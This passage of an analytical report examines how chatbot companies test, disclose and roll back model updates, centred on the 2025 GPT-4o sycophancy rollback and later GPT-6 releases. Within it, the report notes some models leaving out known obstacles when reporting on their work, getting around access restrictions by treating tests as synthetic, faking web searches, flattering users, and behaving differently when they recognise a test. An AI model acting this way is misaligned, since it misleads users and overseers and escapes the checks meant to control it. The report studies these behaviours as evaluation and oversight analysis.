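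In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred people to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. OpenAI provides those API versions so that people can evaluate the models that ChatGPT uses. Kirgis and colleagues also found that one API model's behaviour reversed completely between tests two months apart. A company that tests a candidate outside the finished product may therefore find that it behaves better or worse than it will in the product.

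The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface and no real users, and its two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours). The researchers tested GPT-4o after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than three months after the rollback, so the version they used may have differed from GG.

Other comparisons don't show how much the rollback itself helped, because none of them tests HH against GG. In October 2025 the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers behind a sycophancy benchmark told VentureBeat soon after the rollback that they had used a GPT-4o model from late 2024, which predated both HH and GG.

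This comparison is now harder to make. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users objected. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and removed the matching API version on 17 February. These removals ended both kinds of access that Kirgis and colleagues had used.

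### What court filings have added

More may come out through lawsuits, because courts can require a company to produce internal documents. Nearly a dozen lawsuits centred on GPT-4o when OpenAI announced its retirement in early 2026, according to Futurism. Similar cases have proceeded together in San Francisco Superior Court since 3 February 2026. The filings contain plaintiffs' allegations, which OpenAI can contest.

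The most specific allegation about testing concerns GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs in a suit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut claim OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week, over its safety team's objections, to beat Google to market by a day. If true, OpenAI overruled internal warnings a year before HH, but that would not show what happened in April 2025.

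Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a woman who died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother alleges that OpenAI knowingly calibrated ChatGPT to keep her daughter engaged at the expense of her safety. The death came more than two months after OpenAI withdrew the April update, HH, so if the court accepts the allegation, that would suggest the problem lay in GPT-4o's design more generally.

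Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. Neither OpenAI nor the Times has named the person who made the final decision on HH, and evidence for this allegation could help identify them. But the allegation covers ChatGPT's features in general, so the state would need to show that Altman chose this update.

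### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI listed its planned changes in both posts. Most respond to a specific failure in April:

| What went wrong | What OpenAI promised | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour was not a formal reason to stop a launch | Approve behaviour explicitly for each launch and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block it, even when A/B results look good | 2 May |
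| No launch test tracked sycophancy | Add sycophancy tests to the launch process and write more tests of the Model Spec | Both |
| Metrics outweighed expert testers | Give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision | 2 May |
| Few users tried the update before release | Let more users test updates early, in some cases through an opt-in "alpha" phase | Both |
| The A/B test lacked the right signals | Improve A/B tests | 2 May |
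| Training relied too much on short-term feedback | Give much more weight to long-term satisfaction; change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy; strengthen its honesty | 29 April |
| One default personality had to suit every user | Offer several default personalities, let users adjust behaviour in real time and explore "democratic" feedback on the defaults | 29 April |
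| Users learned little about the update | Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | 2 May |

OpenAI's promises vary in strength. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence, which would have applied to HH if staff had judged the testers' concerns serious enough. But it planned to use an alpha phase only "in some cases", and it did not say how it would improve its A/B tests or measure the long-term satisfaction it promised to weight more heavily.

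OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* criticises this and argues that the company should use such ratings only to assess models. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, went further, arguing that a model trained on users' reactions will learn to manipulate users, just as one trained to score well on a mathematics test may learn to cheat. OpenAI held that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

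The same blog post proposes giving expert testers a veto, so that anyone who wanted to launch over their objections would have to persuade them first. OpenAI's promise is somewhat weaker. Testers' doubts can now block a launch, but the company did not say how many testers must object or who decides whether their objections are serious enough.

OpenAI also remained interested in how often people return. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it felt colder. In October, Turley told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

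## Which evidence can stop a launch

OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests can prevent a bad release only if the company treats a bad score as a reason to hold a launch and gives someone the authority to do so.

### Blocking and tracked evaluations

A blocking evaluation has a pass mark, and a candidate that misses it can't launch until staff fix the fault. With a tracked evaluation, staff record the score and compare it over time, but they don't have to act on a bad score. The same prompts can be used in either kind of evaluation.

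A company can set the pass mark as a fixed score or as a maximum loss compared with the version in use. A fixed mark of 90 would let through a model that had dropped from 96 to 91. A maximum loss of 2 points would catch that drop, but five updates in a row could each lose 2 points and still pass, for a total loss of 10. Companies can avoid this by comparing each update with the best version they have released instead of the latest.

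Some tests should start as tracked rather than blocking, because a faulty test can block a good update or pass a bad one. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected the health scores it had published for its GPT-6 Astra model because it had misconfigured the test. A trial period gives staff time to find such errors, but without an end date the test may never become blocking.

Software can check whether a model meets a set score, but a person has to judge a tester's doubt about its tone. OpenAI's 2025 promises didn't specify who that person would be. A delay sets back the staff who built the update or are responsible for growth, while a bad release mostly hurts users. A company therefore has reason to give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date, and to require anyone who overrules that person to record why.

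### Weighing a delay against a bad release

When a favourable A/B test conflicts with testers' doubts, the company has to compare the cost of delaying a good update with the cost of releasing a bad one. It should hold the update if:

p × B > (1 − p) × D

A company should hold an update if p, the probability that the update is bad, is above D / (B + D), where B is the harm a bad update would do before the company reversed it and D is the benefit users would lose if the company delayed a good one. If a bad release would do ten times as much harm as delaying a good one, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the company should hold some updates that are probably fine.

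Under this rule, testers don't have to show that an update is bad, only make it likely enough to cross the threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 20 updates has a serious behavioural fault. Five experts try each candidate, and each objects to half of the bad updates and a tenth of the good ones. If two of the five object, that result is about 4.3 times as likely with a bad update as with a good one, so the probability that the update is bad rises from 5% to 18%.

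Whether the A/B test should reassure the company depends on what the testers are worried about. The table compares two cases, taking D as 1 and B as 10:

| | Testers think the model flatters | Testers think short answers leave out steps |
|---|---|---|
| What the A/B test measured | Ratings and return visits, which flattery can raise | How often people had to ask again, which did not rise |
| Probability of a bad update before the A/B test | 18% | 18% |
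| Probability after it | 18% | 2% |
| Expected cost of releasing | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected cost of holding | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Decision | Hold | Release |

In the flattery case, good and bad updates are about equally likely to do well in the A/B test, so the result doesn't change the probability. In the other case, the test measured the problem the testers described. The 2% comes from assuming that a good update would give this reassuring result 90% of the time and a faulty one 10%.

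The calculation also assumes that the testers formed their views independently. If the second objector was only repeating the first one's doubt, the company has four independent opinions, one of which is an objection. The probability in the flattery case is then about 4%, and the company should release the update. Staff should therefore write down their judgements before discussing them.

A company can also delay a launch briefly to test for the suspected problem. Suppose holding the update delays it by two weeks, while a flattery test takes two days, catches 90% of flattering models and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Testing first and following the result has an expected loss of about 0.4, half that of holding the update for the full two weeks.

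A staged rollout reduces B. If releasing to a small group first cut the harm of a bad update to a tenth, B would equal D and the threshold would rise to 50%. This assumes staff can detect the fault during the small release.

### What became of the May 2025 promises

OpenAI has most visibly kept its promise to explain what is wrong with an update as well as what is better. In 2025 it published system cards, which report on safety testing, for big launches, and it now publishes comparisons for smaller updates too. In October 2025 it compared the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the one it launched on 3 October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It reported that the October version gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

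OpenAI has also added tests of behaviour. LLMBase's *OpenAI GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum Expands Mental Health and Emotional Reliance Evaluations* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the company was testing new models for unhealthy emotional dependence and for their responses to signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the models it brought to ChatGPT in October 2026, covers hallucinations, deception of users, mental health conversations with simulated users, and cases flagged by real users.

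It is harder to tell whether bad results on these tests stop launches. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reported on the same card in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026). On a test of emotional reliance among users under 18, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734, down from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model it replaced. Scores for self-harm, gore and sexual content also fell. OpenAI still released the model to free users.

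If the reliance score is the share of acceptable answers, as in OpenAI's earlier cards, unacceptable answers rose from about 7% to 27% of answers on the test. Companies usually choose hard prompts for such tests, so the rate in ordinary conversations is probably lower. But a model that fails more than three times as often on hard prompts may well fail more often in ordinary use too.

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol despite finding that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. It also found them less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. Both findings are from OpenAI's card for the models, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the AI commentator thezvi.

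In 2025 OpenAI promised to block launches over deception or poor reliability. Unless it publishes its pass marks, outsiders can't tell whether these declines were within a limit it had already set or whether staff accepted them after seeing the results. Outsiders also can't tell from the cards how often behaviour has stopped a launch, because a blocked candidate may never get a card.

There is less public evidence of the promised opt-in "alpha" phase. OpenAI offers early access to some features, such as a beta that lets its "dots" (agents that keep working between conversations) text users. But in its October 2026 notes on GPT-6, OpenAI didn't mention an opt-in stage before the model reached paying users. It may have run one without announcing it.

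Testing for tone may also have become harder. OpenAI's new Model Spec, published in October 2026, dropped most of the detailed style rules, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. The model should now adapt its tone to each person's preferences. Staff can test a fixed rule, such as one against praising every question, on any set of prompts. But they can't test whether the tone suits someone without knowing what that person prefers, and some people prefer flattery.

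### Testing a candidate on realistic conversations

Traditional tests use difficult prompts that staff write or select. These help find a model's worst behaviour, but don't show how often it will occur after release. OpenAI estimates that frequency by replaying past conversations before staged rollouts, a method it calls deployment simulation.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI makes and checks these estimates. Software searches the candidate's replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Staff then finalise the instructions for a grading model, which counts how often each kind occurs. After release, the same grading model counts them in real conversations, so the company can compare its forecast with the actual rates.

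The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use.

When a behaviour's real rate changed a lot, forecasts from OpenAI's usual tests, which used prompts that had previously made models misbehave, got the direction right in 54% of cases, compared with 92% for the simulation. Most of the simulation's forecasts of the rate itself were within a factor of two to five of the real figure.

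The simulation did less well against a simpler forecast that rates would stay the same. It was closer to the real rate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, and its average accuracy was no better. The simulation was more accurate than the simpler forecast when rates changed a lot, but staff don't know in advance which rates will.

The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

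Errors of this size matter when staff use a forecast to decide whether to launch. Suppose a company won't accept more than 10 cases of a misbehaviour per 100,000 replies. If forecasts can be five times too low, staff should approve the launch only when the forecast is below 2. The forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking would have passed this rule, although the real rate was more than three times the limit of 10.

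The simulation is also harder for models to recognise as a test than traditional tests are. This is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests.

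Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. 华尔街见闻 reported that GPT-6 Luna got around access restrictions 15.9% of the time in the October 2026 tests. OpenAI said its models often justified forbidden actions by reasoning that the environment was synthetic. When a model reasons this way, a bad score may overstate how badly it would behave in real use.

Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools and change files, and an unreleased model could do real damage if it acted on live systems. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own staff. When that model could see the original session, the code, and records of past tool use, a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Without those aids, the judge chose the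 simulated session 11.6% of the time.

Rare faults are as hard to find in simulation as in a canary. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 10 million. The method tests one reply at a time, so it may miss harm that builds up over a long exchange, although the researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns. The count also depends on how accurate the grading model is. A simulation could have exposed the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update only if the automated search had detected it or staff had written grading instructions for it.

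Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes it for governments and independent researchers, who can't see companies' private conversations. The paper tests it on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to decide a launch.

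### The GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October 2026

OpenAI released the briefer, less flattering version of GPT-6 Luna knowing it was less accurate. According to Tom's Guide, the update went to Free and Go users and people using ChatGPT without an account. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they use up their GPT-6 messages.

Luna's answers had become much longer that month. On HealthBench Professional, a set of health questions, they averaged 5,289 characters, compared with 2,920 for GPT-5.6 Luna, according to 华尔街见闻. Infobae (2026) reported the following results from OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card:

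| Measure | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average length of answers, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| Factual errors | Lower on all six measures | Higher on all six measures |

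The score fell most on the hardest health questions, by about a sixth. The drop on MentalHealthBench is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old version's was similar and the errors were independent, the 95% interval for the drop is about 0.4 to 5.7 points.

Doctors wrote HealthBench's scoring criteria, which cover factual accuracy, completeness, communication and whether the model refers people to medical care when they need it, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*. The six measures of factual errors show that accuracy fell. A lower HealthBench score alone would not show this, because answers can lose points for leaving out useful information without saying anything false.

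The choice of comparison also affects how the update looks. Free users got a model that made more factual errors than the one they had the day before, but fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI had reported in August that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

The two-cost rule needs adapting here because OpenAI already knew the update's drawbacks and had to weigh them against its benefits. Suppose the update removes flattery from 10 answers in every 100 and adds a factual error to 1. It does more good than harm if an error is five times as bad as flattery, but not if an error is twenty times as bad.

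Outsiders can't do this calculation for the real update. The addendum shows the factual error rates only in a chart, without figures in the text. According to Infobae, the website Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's announcement included no example conversations or comparative results for flattery. OpenAI therefore published more about what the update made worse than about the intended improvement.

### What disclosure achieves when the update ships anyway

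Disclosure gave most people who received the update no choice. Free users could not return to the 7 October version. They could ask for a different tone in ChatGPT's custom instructions, but that would not make the model more accurate. When OpenAI began moving paying customers to the more accurate GPT-6.2 in late November, it gave no date for Free and Go users, according to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

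Disclosure can still help people decide how far to trust an answer. Someone who knows that the free model has become less accurate on health questions may check with a pharmacist. But few users are likely to read an addendum to a system card. On 30 October, OpenAI's main ChatGPT release notes listed the previous day's change to usage limits but not the Luna update, though press reports quoted other release notes that mentioned it.

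Disclosure is more useful to outsiders who follow these models closely. Journalists used the addendum to report the loss of accuracy. Researchers can compare the next version with both October versions to see whether OpenAI has recovered the lost points.

Published results may also matter in court. According to Tom's Guide, Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of hiding features that make ChatGPT unusually flattering in order to keep people, including minors, on the platform. OpenAI's published scores would help it answer a claim that it hid the Luna update's loss of accuracy, but they would help less with a claim about flattery, for which it published no scores.

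Disclosure can also discourage testing. A company that publishes a fall in its health scores gets bad press, while a competitor that runs no such test has nothing to report. Independent tests on public conversations would reduce this disadvantage, because they could cover companies that publish little.

Before testing an update, a company could make disclosure more effective by announcing the largest loss it will accept. If OpenAI had set a limit of 2 points on HealthBench, the 2.2-point fall would have exceeded it, and the company would have had to hold the update or explain the exception.

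## How a rollback is carried out and what it cannot undo

OpenAI accepted the loss of accuracy in the October 2026 version of GPT-6 Luna and released it. When an update does more damage than a company will accept, the company has to return users to an earlier version. Staff have to notice the fault and decide to act, and they may patch the product to limit the damage. They then choose a version to restore, move users to it and check that the fault has gone.

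### Noticing the fault and deciding to act

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring software detected the faulty version of o4-mini within a week because it was already counting content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, and a check of length alone would have missed the fault. The company had no similar count for flattery in April, so staff took two days to conclude that the GPT-4o update should be rolled back.

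Staff can roll back an update before they find the cause of a fault. When OpenAI wrote about the flattery on 2 May, three days after its rollback finished, it still had only an "early assessment". But staff do need to know which layer to reverse. During Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025, restoring older weights would not have helped, because the fault lay in the systems that ran them. Engineers should also keep a copy of the faulty version, with its prompt and settings, so that they can reproduce the fault after the rollback.

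### Patching the prompt first

OpenAI patched GPT-4o's system prompt the night before it began restoring the old weights. A system prompt is faster to change than weights because it is a short text that software adds to each request. Engineers can replace it without touching the weights, and the next request uses the new wording. Most of the time goes into writing and testing the text.

An early patch can prevent much of the harm a faulty update does before a rollback is finished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the update does 1 unit of harm an hour, and engineers start moving traffic 12 hours after the decision to roll back and take another 24 to finish. The update does 12 units of harm before the move and 12 during it, because on average half the users are still on the faulty version during the move. If a patch 3 hours after the decision halves the hourly harm, the total falls from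 24 units to 13.5.

A patch is itself an update, and staff release it to everyone with little testing. Anthropic tested a limit on the length of Claude Code's answers for weeks, and it still made two models worse. A patch can also hide how serious the underlying fault is, because complaints fall even though the weights have not changed.

### Why replacing the weights takes longer

OpenAI gave no engineering details to explain why the GPT-4o rollback took about a day, but several constraints apply to any large model.

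Computing capacity can limit how quickly a rollback finishes. A server has to load a model's weights into the memory of its chips before it can answer, and a large model may fill that memory, leaving no room for a second version. Suppose a service has 1,100 servers and needs 1,000 of them at its busiest, so engineers can take only 100 out of use at a time. If each batch needs two hours to finish its current answers, load the old weights and pass a check, all 11 batches take 22 hours. When demand falls to 600 servers, engineers can convert 500 at once and finish in three batches, or six hours. Keeping a complete second set of servers loaded with the old version would let them switch almost immediately, but would double the hardware.

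Copies of the weights also have to reach every data centre. If 100 servers each request a one-terabyte file from shared storage that sends a total of 100 gigabits a second, the transfer takes about 2.2 hours. Servers that still have the old file on disk can skip this step. Each type of chip may need its own build of the serving software, and a company that sells its model through other firms' clouds has to coordinate with them. Anthropic's routing fix of September 2025 took 12 days to reach all of its own service and Google's cloud, and 14 to reach Amazon's.

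A rollback temporarily increases the load on servers. Servers cache the intermediate calculations for a conversation so that they don't have to process the whole text again at each message. Those calculations depend on the weights, so the restored model can't use them. In a conversation of 20,000 tokens, a new message of 100 tokens normally requires processing about 100 tokens, but just after the switch it requires processing 20,100. If millions of conversations switch together, the extra work can slow the service or bring it down. Changing the system prompt also makes some cached calculations useless, because the prompt comes at the start of the text.

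### Choosing the version to restore

To restore an earlier version, a company must have kept its weights and the prompt, settings and serving code used with them, because users' experience depended on all of these. If engineers combine the old weights with a prompt they wrote to restrain the new ones, they create a version that nobody has tested. The application may have changed too. If it now saves users' memories in a new format, for example, the older version may be unable to read them.

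Keeping old versions available takes up hardware that could serve newer ones. OpenAI gave this reason in May 2026 when it announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT. Keeping the previous version loaded makes a rollback faster, but the company pays for that hardware the whole time, even if it never needs the rollback.

The previous version isn't always a safe choice. GG, the GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025, had already drawn complaints about flattery. The day before OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, The Decoder described the model as known for a people-pleasing style.

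An older version may also lack later safety improvements. By OpenAI's own figures, undoing its October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model because of an unrelated fault would have given users about three to five times as many poor responses in sensitive conversations.

Once staff have a test for the new fault, they can run it on every stored version before choosing which one to restore. Suppose the faulty update flatters users in 40 of 100 test conversations, the previous version in 20, and a version from three months earlier in 8, but the oldest version solves 10 fewer of 100 mathematics problems. Staff can then weigh the flattery against the lost mathematical skill instead of assuming that the previous version is sound. Neither of OpenAI's posts about the April rollback gives flattery scores for any version.

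If no stored version is acceptable, the company can correct the current one and release it as a new update, which engineers call rolling forward. Correcting a faulty line of code may take an hour, but correcting a personality fault in the weights requires more training and new tests, so users may need a patch or an imperfect older model in the meantime.

### Moving users back and checking the result

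A rollback can overload servers or expose an old fault, so engineers usually move traffic in steps, as they do with a release. They have to go faster than in a release because users who haven't been moved yet still have the faulty version. A company that knows which users face the most risk could move them first. For the GPT-4o update, that might have meant accounts with very long conversations about personal matters.

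Returning users to the old version in stages also lets staff test their diagnosis. If software chooses at random which users return first, staff can compare them with the users still waiting. Less flattery in the model's responses to the first group would confirm that the old version helps. If engineers instead move one region at a time, differences between regions could explain the result.

Other changes during the same days make this comparison harder. OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's Standard thinking time on 3 February 2026 and restored its Extended thinking time on 4 February. Either change might have affected the number of complaints about rushed answers across the whole product, so staff could separate their effects only by checking which setting each user had chosen.

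Staff should also check that no server still has the faulty version. On each platform, they should repeat each prompt that exposed the fault many times.

### How long users were exposed

OpenAI and Anthropic gave these dates in their own accounts:

| Change | Date shipped | Date reversed | Days exposed | Layer changed | Reason for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 | 3–5 | Weights | Flattery |
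| o4-mini update | Less than a week before 6 June 2025 | 6 June 2025 | Fewer than 7 | Model version | Rise in content flags |
| Removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | 8 August (promised to Plus users); 12 August (all paying users) | Up to about 5 for paying users | Choice of models | Users' protests |
| Shorter Extended thinking in GPT-5.2 | 10 January 2026 | 4 February 2026 | 25 | Settings | Accidental change |
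| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 | Settings | Users found the tool less intelligent |

The two changes to settings lasted longest, although settings are among the easiest things to reverse. Most of the delay came before the companies decided to act. Carrying out the rollbacks faster would have saved at most about a day in the GPT-4o case and almost nothing in the settings cases, where a quicker decision could have saved weeks.

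The number of days a fault is live is also a poor measure of total harm, because faults affect different numbers of users. The GPT-4o update reached almost everyone who used ChatGPT, while the GPT-5.2 error affected only people who had chosen Extended thinking.

### What remains after a rollback

A rollback changes later answers but cannot undo what people did because of earlier ones. If someone had resigned from a job after ChatGPT praised a weak business plan, the 29 April rollback would not have reversed the resignation. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions telling individual users which conversations the withdrawn model had answered. A chatbot company could add a notice to the affected conversations, much as a car maker contacts owners when it recalls a faulty part. Most of the answers would have been harmless, so the notice would worry some people needlessly, but it would also reach users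 who were about to act on bad advice.

Memories saved by the faulty model can still affect the restored version. OpenAI said the April update also changed when ChatGPT saved memories. Suppose the flattering model had saved a note that a user was a gifted entrepreneur whose family didn't understand them. The restored model would receive that note as a fact and might flatter the user because of it. OpenAI didn't say whether it had checked the memories saved during those days. Engineers could record the date and model version for each memory, then review or delete those the faulty version wrote. Deleting them all would also remove useful facts, such as a user's allergy.

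Conversation histories have a similar effect. The restored model continues the existing text, including the faulty version's praise, which makes further praise more likely. Users can avoid this by starting a new conversation, but someone in a long personal exchange may not want to. Whenever a company replaces a model, the old model's text likewise influences the new one in continued conversations. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models.

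The company also keeps the ratings that users gave the faulty version. If the fault lasted four days and the company trains the next model on 90 days of ratings, those four days make up about 4% of the data at a steady rate of rating. The share could be higher, because a striking change in personality may prompt more users to rate answers. Thumbs-up ratings for flattering answers would then push the next model towards the same fault. Staff can leave out those days if each rating is labelled with the version that produced the answer. But they would also lose the thumbs-down ratings from users who objected to flattery, which are examples of what the next model should avoid. OpenAI does not explain in either of its posts what happened to the April ratings.

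Rolling back weights also removes the update's improvements. Users lost the April update's gains in science and mathematics along with the flattery. Engineers can undo one line of a prompt and keep the rest, but training mixes all its changes into the same set of weights. A company generally has to train again to remove the flattery and keep the gains.

### The return of GPT-4o in August 2025

Users sometimes demand an old version when the company sees no fault in the new one. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025) recorded in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave ordinary users no transition period and moved their old conversations to GPT-5. Organisations on the Enterprise and Edu plans had 60 days, according to VentureBeat.

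The next day Sam Altman told Reddit users "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Fortune, 2026) and promised that Plus subscribers could keep choosing GPT-4o. He said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to offer it. On 12 August he extended access to all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. GPT-4o returned to their main menu, and VentureBeat reported that another setting, on by default, brought back GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Altman said GPT-4.5 "costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models.

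GPT-5 remained the default, and free users did not get GPT-4o back. OpenAI was able to run both models at short notice partly because it had kept GPT-4o running for businesses and in the API.

Some early complaints about GPT-5 may have been due to a fault at its launch. The software that chose between its fast and slow models failed for part of 7 August, and Altman wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Users who compared it with GPT-4o that day were judging a partly broken GPT-5. Repairing the fault could resolve their complaints, but not those of users who missed GPT-4o's manner.

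OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro users had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The protesters seem to have had similar reasons. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign, in which about 27% showed emotional attachment to the model and 13% showed dependence on it for work. Losing the choice of model was an important trigger for the protests, which helps explain why a menu option could satisfy people even though the default didn't change.

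Restoring the older model gave people time to adapt, but Kirgis and colleagues later tested both models in ChatGPT and found that the older one was more likely to reinforce delusions. OpenAI could have kept it only for people with work in progress, but would then have had to judge whose reasons were good enough. Letting all paying users choose avoided that judgement but left the safety risk with those who chose the older model, some of whom may have been the most vulnerable to it.

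OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January 2026 and carried it out 15 days later, on 13 February. According to OpenAI, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use the model in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o, but most users got less than OpenAI gave later that year for GPT-4.5 (30 days) and o3 (90 days).

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It did not say whether that meant all users or only paying ones. If it meant all users, the figure included free users, who couldn't choose the model, and so understated its popularity among people who could. In a service with 100 million daily users, even 0.1% is 100,000 people.

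### How people react when a chatbot changes

A study in *Nature Human Behaviour* measured reactions to the launch of GPT-5 and to an earlier change in Replika, an AI companion app. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues collected 54,861 messages posted in Reddit forums about the two products in the 30 days before and after each change. The Replika change came in February 2023, when the app's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes the removal as temporary.

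A language model classified the mood and emotions of each post, and two of the researchers checked 350 posts by hand. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. The increases were about 24.7 and 13 percentage points, according to El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?*

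Replika users mostly expressed sadness, and negative posts stayed above their earlier level on 29 of the next 30 days. ChatGPT users were more often angry or surprised. Their negative posts peaked immediately and fell faster, but remained above the earlier level for the whole period, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). Posts that described losing a friend or partner were more than ten times as likely as other posts to mention mental health concerns.

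Infobae links the different reactions to advance warning. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 beforehand, while Replika's users discovered the change after it happened. But Replika also sells companionship, so its users may have had more to lose. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o for paying users within the first week of the 30 days, which could have shortened the protest. We can't separate these explanations with only two cases, neither of which had a comparison group of similar users whose chatbot stayed the same.

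The researchers also ran seven surveys with 1,452 people. In the main one, active Replika users imagined losing their companion and compared this with losing other things, including a favourite app, a car, a video-game character and a pet. They expected to grieve more for the companion than for any of the others except the pet. People often predict their feelings badly, so the answers are better evidence of how much users value the companion than of how long they would grieve.

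Reddit users are not typical of all chatbot users, and the researchers counted words such as "depressed" without diagnosing anyone. De Freitas, quoted in the Harvard Gazette, thinks average users would react in the same direction but less strongly, though the study didn't test this.

De Freitas and his colleagues recommend gradual updates and access to earlier versions. These measures suit a change of style, where the old version does no particular harm, but they conflict with a safety rollback, where each extra day leaves people with a version that the company believes is hurting them. Removing flattery can be both a change of style and a safety fix, because the warmth that some users would grieve for can be part of the fault. A company could still give notice and explain the reason, and could keep harmless features such as the chatbot's humour or way of greeting people while removing its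 habit of endorsing bad decisions.

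## Quality faults that went unfound for weeks

A company can roll back a fault only after its staff have found it. Anthropic has published accounts of two periods, August to September 2025 and March to April 2026, when users complained for weeks before engineers found the causes. The faults were in the serving code, the settings and the application around the models, not in changes to the models' weights.

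### Three infrastructure faults in August 2025

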